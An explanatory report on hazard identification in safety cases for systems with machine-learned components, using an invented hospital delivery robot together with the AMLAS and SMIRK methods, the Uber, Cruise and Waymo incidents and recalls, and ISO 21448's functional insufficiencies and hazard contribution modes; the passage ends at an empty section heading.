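# Hazard identification in safety cases for systems with learned components

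## What is a safety case, and why does it depend on the list of hazards?

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. Engineers have long written safety cases for aircraft, railways and military equipment. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) lists nuclear energy, medical devices and air-traffic control among the fields whose standards or regulations require one. On 24 June 2026, a UN forum adopted the first global regulation for fully driverless systems, and Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes the regulation as centred on a safety-case approach. Manufacturers must show that their system poses no unreasonable risk and, according to UN News' *New global rules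 clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), that it drives at least as well as a competent human.

Under guidance from the UK Ministry of Defence (MOD), project teams start the safety case at the concept stage, when they set requirements, and continue it through development and manufacture. Starting early matters because the hazards a team lists at the beginning determine much of what it later builds and tests, and the team can only argue about hazards it has thought of. According to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), the classical safety case rests on the premise that its evidence is complete when engineers have analysed all the hazards.

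### The hospital robot and the basic terms

From here on, this report uses an invented hospital robot as its example. The robot is a waist-high cart that carries medicines, meals and laboratory samples along the ground-floor corridors of one hospital, day and night, at no more than walking pace. It shares those corridors with staff, visitors, porters pushing beds, and patients on foot or in wheelchairs. A learned person detector turns each image from a forward-facing camera into a list of the people in view and their positions. Ordinary hand-written software uses the list to set the robot's speed and path. The robot moves at walking pace when the corridor is clear, slows down near people, and stops when somebody is in the way. The camera is its only sensor that can detect a person before contact. If the robot has stood still for half a minute, or if the detector reports low confidence, it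 calls a remote assistant, a member of staff at a desk elsewhere in the building who looks at the camera picture and can tell the robot to wait, turn back or go on.

*Harm* is the injury, damage or other loss that people want to avoid, such as a patient's broken hip. A *hazard* is a state of the system that can lead to harm under some conditions of its surroundings. For example, the robot is in a hazardous state when it is approaching a person at walking pace with too little room left to stop. If the person is an alert nurse who steps aside, no harm results, but a patient on crutches may fall. *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis* (Thomas, 2013) defines a hazard similarly, as a system state that leads to an accident when combined with worst-case surroundings. This definition is useful because engineers have some control over the robot's state but little over who is in the corridor.

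*Risk* combines how bad the harm would be with how likely it is, for example a broken hip about once in twenty years of service. Slides from NDIA (2014), a US defence-industry association, quote a military standard under which assessors pair one severity category with one probability level for each hazard to get a rating from "High" to "Low". A *scenario* is a sequence of situations and events that the system may meet, such as a visitor backing out of a ward door as the robot passes. The *operating domain* is the stated set of conditions in which the system should work, here the dry, level, lit corridors of one floor. A *learned component* is a part whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from hand-written rules, like the robot's person detector.

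### Claims, argument and evidence

A safety case contains claims, evidence and arguments. In Lee and colleagues' terms, a claim is a statement that is either true or false, evidence is an artefact that establishes facts, such as a test report, and an argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. Safety case writers usually break a broad claim into narrower ones until a piece of evidence can support each one directly. They also record the setting and assumptions under which the claims hold.

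A very small safety case for the hospital robot might open with the top claim that the robot is acceptably safe for making deliveries in the ground-floor corridors, day and night. The supporting argument would be that the team has identified the robot's hazards and reduced the risk from each to an acceptable level. The lower part of the case could look like this.

| Hazard | Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
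| The robot closes on a person with too little room left to stop | The detector reports people early enough for the robot to stop | Detector tests on images from these corridors; braking measurements with a full load |
| The robot stands across a route that a resuscitation team needs | The robot clears the route within ten seconds of a staff request | Drills with beds and staff; records of needless stops |
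| The robot sets off on the assistant's command although the assistant's picture is out of date | The robot ignores commands that rest on an old picture | Trials with a deliberately slow network; review of the command software |

Teams decide separately how low a risk has to be. In *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021) suggest taking acceptance criteria from the performance of an existing system, from standards, or from people who know the setting well. For the robot, the obvious comparison is a porter with a trolley. They also want teams to account for what people contribute and how they fail, for example by trusting the machine out of habit. If the team relies on the remote assistant to catch what the detector misses, the hazard list should also include the assistant approving a move too readily.

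The table supports only one of the two halves of the argument over the robot's hazards. Even if every row is sound, the top claim could still be false because of a fourth hazard that nobody wrote down, and no team can prove that no such hazard exists.

### From hazard to requirement, data and test

AMLAS, a method from the University of York, shows how much hangs on the list. A team uses it to build the part of a safety case that covers a learned component, in six stages. The team

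1. works out which of the system's safety requirements fall to the component;
2. turns those into requirements that someone can measure on a trained model;
3. specifies and collects the data;
4. trains the model;
5. verifies it on data that the developers have not seen;
6. tests it again inside the whole system.

The input to the first stage is the set of system safety requirements, and these come out of hazard identification and risk analysis.

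Paterson and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that must detect stop signs. The hazard is that the car misses a sign and drives into a junction. They first ask how many missed signs per 1,000 miles would be acceptable, perhaps by comparison with a careful human driver, and how many signs a car meets in that distance. From these they calculate a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera captures many frames of each sign, so they can convert that chance into a share of frames. The car's top speed and worst-case braking determine the distance at which detection has to start. The resulting requirement is that the detector find a stop sign on the car's path in 95% of the frames in which one is within 80 metres.

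Two more hazards lead to two more requirements. A car that brakes for a sign that does not exist may be hit from behind, so the chance of a false detection in each frame has to stay below 1%. A sign that the detector puts in the wrong place may apply to a different road, so the position has to be right to within 1.2 metres. Paterson and colleagues combine all three requirements into one score for the model, mean average precision, which reflects missed signs, false detections and position errors. The score has to reach 0.90 and hold up under specified ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscured signs and damaged signs.

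Those ranges in turn determine what data the team needs, because it must have samples of every viable combination of conditions. The ranges in the example give 1,728 combinations before anyone removes the impossible ones. In the example, the analysts find too few images with heavy rain and add synthetic ones. Testers concentrate on the extremes, especially fog, and look for the fog density at which the score drops below 0.90. Hawkins and colleagues require at least one verification activity for every safety requirement on the model. The figures are illustrative, but each traces back to a hazard on the list.

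A hazard left off the list gets no requirement, data, test or acceptance criterion. Suppose nobody had listed the hazard of braking for a stop sign that is not there. There would be no 1% limit, and only missed signs would count against a model, so the team might well pick a detector that reports a stop sign at any trace of red. Nobody would have a reason to collect pictures of advertising boards that resemble signs, and the testers would report a pass.

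The system may still turn out safe in that respect, since training images sometimes happen to contain the right cases, but the safety case cannot show it. Learned components rely on such luck more than ordinary software does. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) explains that an ordinary component has a written functional specification, whereas the specification of a learned one is its set of training examples. It adds that machine-learning methods tend to favour common cases and make more mistakes in rare ones. A learned component is therefore less likely to handle a hazard safely by chance if the hazard arises only in rare situations.

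The argument that opens an AMLAS safety case contains an explicit assumption that the system safety process has already identified the component's safety requirements. Hawkins and colleagues leave the support for that assumption to the safety case for the whole system, which SACE, a companion York method, covers. AMLAS also requires the team to analyse the model's outputs in detail and report any new kind of failure back to the system-level assessment. This will catch some omissions from the list of hazards, but it works less well for situations missing from the data, because the team chose the data with the original list in hand.

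In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) used AMLAS to build a complete public safety case, so an outsider can trace a real hazard list through to numerical requirements. SMIRK is an emergency braking system for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. Its operating domain is deliberately narrow: a single-lane country road in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian. All the partner organisations identified two hazards in a workshop: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking", where the car brakes with no pedestrian in its way. Each hazard became a requirement on the learned component and then a set of numerical limits. For example, the detector may miss no more than 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres, and its false positives per image may not exceed 0.1% within 80 metres. For training and testing, the simulator generated 4,928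 scenarios with pedestrians and 100 with other objects.

The AMLAS guidance offers a sample requirement that the component identify a person in any pose. Borg and colleagues narrowed it to upright poses and stated that SMIRK is not designed for other poses, so their safety case does not cover people sitting or lying on the road. The data requirements call for every camera angle on an upright pedestrian, the simulated figures cross or follow the road in straight lines, and no pass mark concerns someone who has collapsed in the lane. This is a legitimate way to limit a safety case, and Borg and colleagues warn that nobody should put SMIRK in a real vehicle. But the data and test results would look the same if nobody had considered that people lie on roads.

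### Unlisted, underrated or badly controlled

After an accident, people often say that the safety case "missed" the danger, but the word covers different failures, and the remedy depends on which one occurred. The RAF's Nimrod XV230, a military aircraft, caught fire in the air over Afghanistan on 2 September 2006, and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case "missed the key dangers", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *The Nimrod Review*. Haddon-Cave, who wrote the review, repeated in *Zen and Safety Cases* (2017) that the safety case had missed obvious risks.

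Yet the critical fire hazard was on the list, as H73. According to a summary of the review, Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the contractor BAE Systems had not properly assessed it and had left it "Open" and "Unclassified", along with a large share of the other hazards. A press report copied into an online forum thread, *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, adds that an RAF officer told the inquest that a meeting in August 2004 had graded an explosion in the bay where the fire began as "improbable", and should have graded it higher. The forum is a weak source, though its account fits the review's. A wider search for hazards would have done little for that aircraft, because the people responsible had already listed this hazard and needed to finish assessing it.

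The hospital robot can fall short in the same way, and in two others. If it ran into a patient who had fainted and was lying in the corridor, an investigator would check the hazard log, where the team records each hazard with its causes, consequences, severity and treatment.

If the hazard log has no entry for people on the floor because nobody at the workshops thought of them, the hazard was *not identified*, and only a better search could have helped. If there is an entry, but the team noted that nurses find fallen patients within minutes, rated the hazard "improbable" and took no further action, it was *identified but judged too unlikely*. The team needed a better estimate, which the hospital's own records of falls might have supplied. In the third case, the team wrote a requirement and collected images, but the images showed colleagues in uniform lying on a brightly lit floor, and the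 detector failed on a patient under a blanket at night. This hazard was *identified but badly controlled*. Tests have a fair chance of exposing that failure, because testers can check the detector against the requirement. An unlisted hazard has no requirement to test against, so testers find it only by accident, if at all.

The evidence that a listed hazard is under control can still be weak, as with ghost braking in SMIRK. The objects that should not trigger the brakes were spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders, and Borg and colleagues name the limited validity of such simulated counterexamples as one of their main lessons. An assessor who reads this can ask for more evidence, but nobody can do that for a hazard missing from the log.

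Whether a hazard counts as unlisted or as listed but badly controlled depends on how specific the team's list is. The entry "the robot hits a person" in a sense covers the patient on the floor, just as SMIRK's "missed pedestrian" would cover a person lying in the road. But the people who collect images and design tests would not learn from such a broad entry that posture matters. Teams often overlook the particular circumstances that lead to a collision rather than the collision itself.

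## Which hazards have accidents and recalls of self-driving cars brought to light?

Self-driving cars provide the best public record of such overlooked circumstances, because US authorities investigate their accidents and publish much of what they find. Two federal bodies do most of this work. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of accidents and makes non-binding recommendations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls, which for self-driving cars usually mean a software update to the whole fleet.

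In the three best-documented cases, a self-driving car killed or injured someone, or drove past children at a bus stop, while doing something its developers had designed it to do. Uber's car relied on a human for emergency braking, Cruise's car pulled over after a collision, and Waymo's cars made way for a bus.

### Tempe, 2018: a pedestrian away from the crosswalk

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the car was driving itself at 45 mph on a dry road with street lighting, with a human operator behind the wheel.

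The system detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact. At 45 mph, the car was then about 110 metres away, several times the distance it needed to brake to a stop on a dry road. The software tracked her until the collision, but it never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. She was crossing where there was no crosswalk, and the design did not account for pedestrians who do that.

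By the time the software determined that a collision was imminent, the situation exceeded what its braking system was specified to handle. The system was designed not to use emergency braking to reduce the severity of an unavoidable impact, and it relied on the operator to intervene. Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic emergency braking. The operator had been looking down towards her phone and looked up about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before it, when the car was travelling at 39 mph.

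The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's inadequate risk assessment, weak supervision of operators, and too little protection against automation complacency, people's tendency to stop watching a machine that usually works.

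The crash therefore involved two hazards. One was that the car could approach a person in the road without recognising what she was or where she was going. This was a functional insufficiency, a limit in a system's specification or abilities that can cause harm even when nothing fails. Someone could have identified it by asking who might be on this road where traffic rules don't allow them. The crash happened on an established test route, on the car's second lap of the evening, so the team could even have watched how people crossed there.

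The other hazard was that the software could reach its limits while nobody was watching the road. A team that relies on the operator as a safety measure may not think to ask what happens if she is looking elsewhere when she needs to intervene.

### San Francisco, 2023: pulling over after a collision

Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran robotaxis in San Francisco with nobody at the wheel. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car ran over her, stopped, and then dragged her 20 feet (6 metres) while pulling over.

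Cruise commissioned an outside investigation, which produced a law firm's report and a separate technical analysis. Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving cars for about 30 years, combined their scattered timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (2024). Times in the table are in seconds from when the Cruise car first touched the pedestrian.

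| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian enters the crosswalk against the signal; the Cruise car is moving at about 5.5 mph |
| −7.7 | The software predicts that she will cross the car's lane; the car keeps accelerating |
| −5.3 | She leaves the car's lane; the car has reached about 13.5 mph |
| −4.8 | The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan are consistent with a collision, but the software does not consider one |
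| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph |
| −2.0 | The Cruise software loses its continuous track of her |
| −0.78 | She enters the Cruise car's lane about 21.5 feet ahead; braking now would avoid contact, but the car speeds up slightly |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph, and the software wrongly registers a side impact |
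| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car stops |
| 1.83 | The car sets off to pull over and drags her at up to 7.7 mph |
| 8.8 | The car comes to its final stop |

The car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, the industry's term for a stable stop meant to reduce the chance of a further crash. The technical analysts found no hardware or software failure, but they did find that a mapping error was one reason the car moved. A side camera showed the woman's feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and neither classified nor tracked them. Remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact, by which time the car was already moving. The car stopped because a wheel slipped against her legs and the software reacted to the slip. Otherwise it might have gone on for up to 100 feet.

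The hazard here is that the car moves off while a person is underneath it or up against it. It comes from a function meant to make the street safer after a collision. That function could be safe only if the software correctly identified the type of collision, which depended on its tracking in the last moments before impact, when the car's own body largely hid the pedestrian from its laser sensors. It would have been useful to ask in advance where a person might be when the car starts to move after a collision, and how the software would detect that.

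The timeline also includes an earlier hazard. The car more than doubled its speed while the pedestrian was in its lane, because a learned component predicted that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman points out that California's rules require drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crosswalk. The obvious question about such a prediction is what happens if the pedestrian stops or turns back.

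Koopman suggests that Cruise may have had the car move so quickly because its cars had repeatedly stopped and blocked traffic, which had drawn heavy public criticism. The team behind the hospital robot could make the same mistake with its rule about clearing the way for a resuscitation team. If the robot has just knocked somebody over and that person is lying against its wheels, moving could injure them further. Koopman proposes that the car wait briefly for a remote assistant after any detected collision, but the same wait in a hospital corridor could delay the resuscitation team.

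California suspended Cruise's permits on 24 October, and on 2 November the company recalled 950 vehicles.

### Austin and Atlanta, 2025 to 2026: making way for a stopped school bus

American school buses flash red lights and extend a stop sign while loading or unloading children. Texas law, for example, requires approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped. In autumn 2025, a video from Atlanta showed a robotaxi from Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, going around a stopped school bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October.

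Waymo gave its explanation in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its cars had long included features to keep them from holding up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. A software release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes determined that a car waiting at a school bus was holding up that bus or another priority vehicle, and then drove the car past the extended stop arm to get out of the way.

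Waymo released the software widely in mid-September. The first event the company knows of happened on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then drove on too early. Engineers identified the behaviour in October, after noticing a rise in such events. Between 5 and 17 November, the company updated all 3,067 affected vehicles. It counted 12 traffic citations related to the behaviour and no collisions.

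Each half of this design is reasonable on its own, but their interaction created the hazard. It was likely to appear with school buses, which are among both the vehicles a car should make way for and those it should wait for. When Waymo designed the feature, somebody could have asked when making way would be wrong. When it changed the prediction method, the question was which other functions used the predictions and what each would do if the predictions shifted.

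Waymo's driving experience gave little protection. NHTSA noted that its system had passed 100 million miles in July 2025. If Waymo is right that the behaviour began with the August release, none of those miles could have revealed it. Koopman, in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, likewise concludes that a good record with earlier software did not predict how the new software would behave around school buses. He leaves open whether the behaviour was new. There is some reason to doubt that it was, because Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May 2025. If any of these came before the August release, that release cannot be the whole explanation.

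The update did not end the violations. The Austin school district told NHTSA of five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total, according to Ekbatani's *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (2026). The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road during school-bus hours, and Waymo refused.

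#### The remote assistant's answer

One of the January incidents had a different cause, at least in part. On 12 January 2026, at about 7:55 a.m., a Waymo car with nobody inside met an oncoming school bus that was picking up children on an undivided street in Austin. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reconstructs the event from video. The car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It then sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No", and the car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the stopped bus. Nobody was hurt.

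The car had stopped, and the software had requested help on the right point. The hazard was that one person's wrong answer was enough to set the car moving. To identify it, a team would have had to ask what happens when the assistant is wrong, and whether the car should need more than a single "No" before it passes a vehicle that may be a school bus. The NTSB is still investigating and has not determined why the assistant gave that answer. Possible causes include a poor picture, a delay, a bad viewing angle and haste, and each would need a different remedy. The hospital robot's team has listed the case in which the assistant's picture is out of date, but an assistant can also misread a current picture.

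#### The recall query of November 2026

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened recall query RQ26006 into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to examine whether an earlier recall had solved the problem. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete, and that the agency wants to know what caused them. In one of the Austin cases, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing the street.

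The total number of incidents is confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had received no citations since March.

Citations are a narrow measure, and the first known event, in September 2025, did not lead to one. Koopman notes that most reports come from Austin because the buses there carry enforcement cameras, whereas in Atlanta somebody has to witness the violation. The months since March also include the summer holidays. The reply therefore does not show whether Waymo has solved the problem or whether it has only become rarer or harder to see, and NHTSA has not yet reached a finding.

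### Closed lanes and police hand signals, 2026

Waymo issued further recalls in 2026 for cars that did not follow temporary changes to the road. In June it recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). Two more recalls followed in November, and each appears to cover the whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). Press reports give different vehicle counts mainly because they cover separate recalls.

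One of the November recalls concerns closed freeway lanes. Waymo recorded eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, all without collisions or injuries. In one episode before the recall, a robotaxi tried to overtake police cars forming a rolling roadblock and briefly drove onto the shoulder. The other recall concerns cars that failed to stay stopped when a police officer signalled by hand.

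In both, a person or a temporary barrier overrides the permanent layout of the road. A team could look for such hazards by listing who or what takes precedence over the map, lane markings and traffic lights, and asking how the car would recognise each. The list would include police officers, road workers, crossing guards and firefighters.

Waymo's remedy for the closed lanes was to suspend freeway driving. This removed the hazard from the operating domain, much as the developers of SMIRK did when they limited their braking system to upright pedestrians. Hand signals are harder to exclude, because a police officer can step into almost any junction. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for the hand-signal recall.

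### Could anyone have known?

All the questions suggested so far came after the event, so they are open to hindsight bias, people's tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once they know that it happened. An analyst who knows that a woman ended up under a Cruise car can easily write the question that leads to that outcome. A team working beforehand would have faced thousands of questions that looked equally good, with no way to tell which would matter.

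A partial check is to remove from each question any detail that could only have come from the accident, and then see whether anyone would still have had a reason to ask it. There was clearly a reason to ask about pedestrians away from crosswalks, since people cross roads wherever it suits them and Arizona has statutes about it. There was also a reason to ask about an inattentive operator, since Uber relied on one person to watch a machine that mostly drove itself.

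Whether analysts could have foreseen the Cruise hazard depends on how specifically it is described. They needed only a description of the pull-over function to ask where a person might be when the car moves off after a collision, because the function runs after collisions, some collisions involve pedestrians, and a pedestrian can end up under a car in many ways. Nobody would have written down the exact sequence, in which a Nissan struck a pedestrian in the next lane and threw her in front of the robotaxi, which then ran over her and misclassified the crash as a side impact.

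The Waymo case is less clear. Anyone who compared the rule about making way with the rule about school buses could have noticed the conflict. It would have been much harder to foresee that a new prediction method would trigger it after the feature had apparently caused no trouble in years of driving. Predictions about other road users presumably affect much of what the car does, so there would have been many functions to reconsider. Testing the car with a stopped school bus before every release might have exposed the behaviour even if nobody had predicted its cause.

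### Unlisted, or listed and mishandled?

Uber, Cruise and Waymo may have considered the foreseeable hazards before their accidents and recalls. They have not published their hazard logs, so outsiders cannot say for certain whether a hazard was missing, underrated or badly controlled, though the investigations offer some clues.

The NTSB's findings on Uber leave it unclear whether the company failed to identify the hazard or failed to control it. The NTSB found that Uber had not adequately managed the "anticipated safety risk" of its system's functional limitations. The word "anticipated" suggests that Uber knew in general terms that its software would misinterpret some road users and relied on the operator to compensate, which would be a failure of control. But the NTSB also found that Uber lacked risk assessment mechanisms and staff with a background in safety management, so it is quite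 possible that nobody had recorded a pedestrian in the middle of a block as a separate hazard. The NTSB was more direct about operator complacency, finding that Uber did not adequately recognise the risk, which suggests that the company had at best underrated it.

Waymo had certainly thought about stopped school buses. Its cars generally slowed or stopped for them before driving on, and someone had designed a prompt for cases where the bus's signals were in doubt. If the hazard log was missing anything, it was probably one of the causes, such as the car making way at the wrong moment, rather than the broad hazard.

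The dates also help to separate failures to identify a hazard from failures to control one. Whatever Waymo's log contained in August 2025, its engineers had identified the making-way behaviour by the end of October, so any later violation with that cause was a failure of control. A later violation with another cause, like the assistant's wrong answer, may show that Waymo had missed a cause of a known hazard. NHTSA's question about the causes of the later incidents is therefore much more useful than a count of them. After the June recall, Waymo knew that its cars could drive into closed roads, so the construction-zone incidents of October and November look much more like a failure to control a known hazard.

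Waymo's handling of the school buses also involved a judgement about how much risk was acceptable. Before deciding on the recall, its safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. The company said publicly that the updated software did better than human drivers. Koopman roughly estimated that the cars' record was perhaps ten times worse than that of human drivers. Outsiders cannot check either claim without the confidential totals, and identifying more hazards would not resolve the disagreement.

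### What counts as a realistic scenario

At Cruise, the dispute is over who decides that a scenario is too far-fetched to consider. After the crash, staff called the idea of tracking a pedestrian through such an impact "unrealistic" and an "insane hypothetical". In an internal discussion, someone argued that it would be unreasonable to expect the other car to speed up and hit the pedestrian, or to expect her to land in the robotaxi's lane. The chief executive called the crash an extremely rare event and kept the fleet running.

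Koopman answers that developers' subjective sense of what is reasonable should not override methodical safety engineering. He argues that a robotaxi will encounter many events it did not cause and nobody predicted in detail, and that it has to respond sensibly to the vast majority of them. He adds that at least some human drivers would have braked or swerved when they saw what happened in the next lane.

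The staff had a point, because the exact sequence was very improbable, tracking a body after such an impact is technically hard, and a team that designed for every chain of events of that length would never finish. Koopman gives no rule for where to stop, and when a method produces many scenarios, people have to decide which ones deserve work. His evidence is also limited because he worked from heavily redacted reports, which he advises readers to treat as favourable to Cruise.

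Still, his argument is stronger, because the staff answered too narrow a question. The car could have avoided dragging the woman by staying where it was after hitting something that might have been a person, without predicting the Nissan's behaviour or following her through the air. Even if the Nissan sequence is unrealistic, that is little evidence of how often a robotaxi will have somebody underneath it, since people can end up there in other ways. For example, a cyclist might fall or a child might run out between parked cars.

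The staff made these remarks after the crash, so they do not show that anyone at Cruise had considered the hazard earlier and dismissed it. If a team had considered it methodically, the hazard log would contain an entry such as "car moves off with a person underneath", with the team's reason for dismissing it.

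## How can a learned component cause harm when nothing has broken?

After a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in 2023, technical analysts found no failure in its hardware or software. Traditional safety analysis has trouble with such cases because analysts look for parts that stop meeting their specification. They consider how each part, such as a hospital robot's brakes or camera, could fail and what would follow. This can identify a cracked lens or a programming error. But a person detector hasn't failed in this sense if it overlooks somebody while running exactly as its developers built it, especially if its requirement allows a few misses.

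The road vehicle standard ISO 26262 covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electronics and software, on the assumption that the intended function is safe as long as the system carries it out. A companion standard on the "safety of the intended functionality" (SOTIF), ISO 21448 (ISO, 2022), drops that assumption. It covers hazards that can arise without a malfunction, for example when a vehicle misperceives its surroundings. ISO notes that such hazards are particularly relevant to machine learning.

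A part that looks harmless in a failure analysis can still be dangerous. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026) gives the example of a perception module rated "QM", which means that ordinary quality management is enough. The module may fail to identify objects under certain conditions and so lead to a hazard.

The boundary between the two standards is partly a convention. ISO concedes that the limits covered by ISO 21448 could count as systematic faults, meaning mistakes built into a design, but argues that they need different measures. A programmer can usually correct a wrong line of code, but if a detector tends to overlook certain people, the team may need new data, another sensor or a narrower operating domain, and some of the tendency will probably remain.

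### Functional insufficiencies and triggering conditions

Under ISO 21448, a functional insufficiency, like the one behind the Uber crash, can be in the specification or in the system's performance. For example, a following-distance rule that leaves a car too close to the vehicle ahead is an insufficiency of specification, while a sensor with too short a range is an insufficiency of performance.

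An insufficiency leads to hazardous behaviour only under a *triggering condition*, a specific circumstance in a scenario. In ISO's example, an emergency braking system on a highway mistakes a road sign for a vehicle and brakes. The insufficiency is the system's poor classification, and the triggering condition is whatever features of the sign and its setting cause the mistake. A car could have this insufficiency for years without encountering such a sign.

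Czarnecki and Kuwajima (2023), in *STEAM & MoSAFE*, set out the whole chain from cause to harm. Suppose the hospital robot's detector is poor at recognising people on crutches. A patient on crutches comes round a corner, the detector misses her, and the robot keeps moving at walking pace. Whether she is harmed depends on the rest of the scenario, including whether she is in the robot's path and can get out of the way.

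Czarnecki and Kuwajima also separate the conditions that affect what the sensors receive from those that affect whether hazardous behaviour leads to harm. The colour of the patient's dressing gown, for example, may affect the detector. A heavy load lengthens the braking distance without changing the image, so a team that looks only for difficult images would miss the load.

### The four groups of scenarios

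ISO 21448 sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether the team knows about them. For the robot, the groups might contain the following.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A nurse walks towards the robot, which slows and stops | A patient lies on the floor, and the team knows that the detector often misses people there |
| Unknown | A visitor carries a cello past the robot; nobody had considered this, but the robot gives way | A patient on crutches crosses the corridor, and nobody has noticed that the detector tends to miss such people |

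The team has to make the known hazardous scenarios acceptably safe and search for the unknown ones. Since the team can never show that it has found them all, ISO 21448 requires evidence that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios meets the acceptance criteria (*Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk*, 2025). A later section covers how testing and field data help with the search.

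Whether a scenario is hazardous depends on what the system does in it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (2025) describes an automated vehicle approaching a row of parked cars with a pedestrian nearby. This scenario becomes hazardous in ISO's sense only if the vehicle behaves hazardously. A software update can therefore change whether a scenario is hazardous. If Waymo's account is right, its August 2025 release made encounters with stopped school buses hazardous, and Waymo did not know this for some weeks.

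### How accurate outputs can also be hazardous

In the example of the patient on crutches, the detector's output is wrong. But an accurate output can also put the whole system into a hazardous state, depending on how the other parts use it. Smith, Denney and Pai (2020) built a classification around this point in *Hazard Contribution Modes of Machine Learning Components*. They compare an output with a margin of accuracy around the best possible answer, with the component's requirement, and with a safety threshold. The threshold comes from an analysis of the whole system, so an output can be accurate, or meet its requirement, and still be unsafe. They also consider whether the team would expect the output after validating the model. These distinctions give four "hazard contribution modes".

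A learned component can cause harm even when the situation was expected and the component's output is accurate. Smith and colleagues describe a lane-keeping car that correctly locates lane markings that no longer apply because of roadworks, and follows them into the next lane. The hospital robot could do something similar when a porter pushes an empty bed towards it. The detector correctly reports the porter four metres away, but the near end of the bed is less than two metres away, and the robot drives into it because its software brakes only for people. The team knew that beds used the corridor, but nobody considered this when deciding what the detector should report.

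**Expected with error.** During validation, the team finds that the detector sometimes places people 30 centimetres too far away. The detector passes because the requirement allows an error of 50 centimetres. But with a full load of meals, the robot has only 20 centimetres to spare when it brakes, and it hits somebody. The requirement is at fault because nobody had checked it against the braking distance.

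The **unexpected and accurate** mode is easiest to see in a component that learns by trial and reward. In Smith and colleagues' example, an unmanned aircraft has learned that banking left is a good way to avoid a collision. When another aircraft appears head-on, the rules of the air require both to bank right, so a left turn takes the unmanned aircraft into the other one's path. For the robot, suppose the hospital replaces a wall at a bend in the corridor with glass. The detector correctly reports people sitting straight ahead behind the glass, so the robot stops and blocks the route of a resuscitation team.

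**Unexpected with error.** A car's detector performs well on average in validation but misses a pedestrian in dark clothing against a dark background. The robot's equivalent is failing to detect the patient on crutches, if nothing in the team's tests suggested that it would.

Smith and colleagues mainly recommend preventing the expected modes, for example by including the known conditions in the training data and tests. For the unexpected modes, they rely more on protection during operation, such as a monitor that catches unsafe outputs or a second component built differently. This protection matters because a team cannot list the unexpected outputs in advance.

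The expected and accurate mode is probably the most useful in a hazard workshop. The team can ask what the rest of the system will do with each correct output, which can reveal hazards even when the detector would pass tests on its own. Smith and colleagues offer the modes as a guide to thinking, not a complete list. Their examples are illustrative, and they did not test whether analysts who use the modes find more hazards.

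### Where the errors come from

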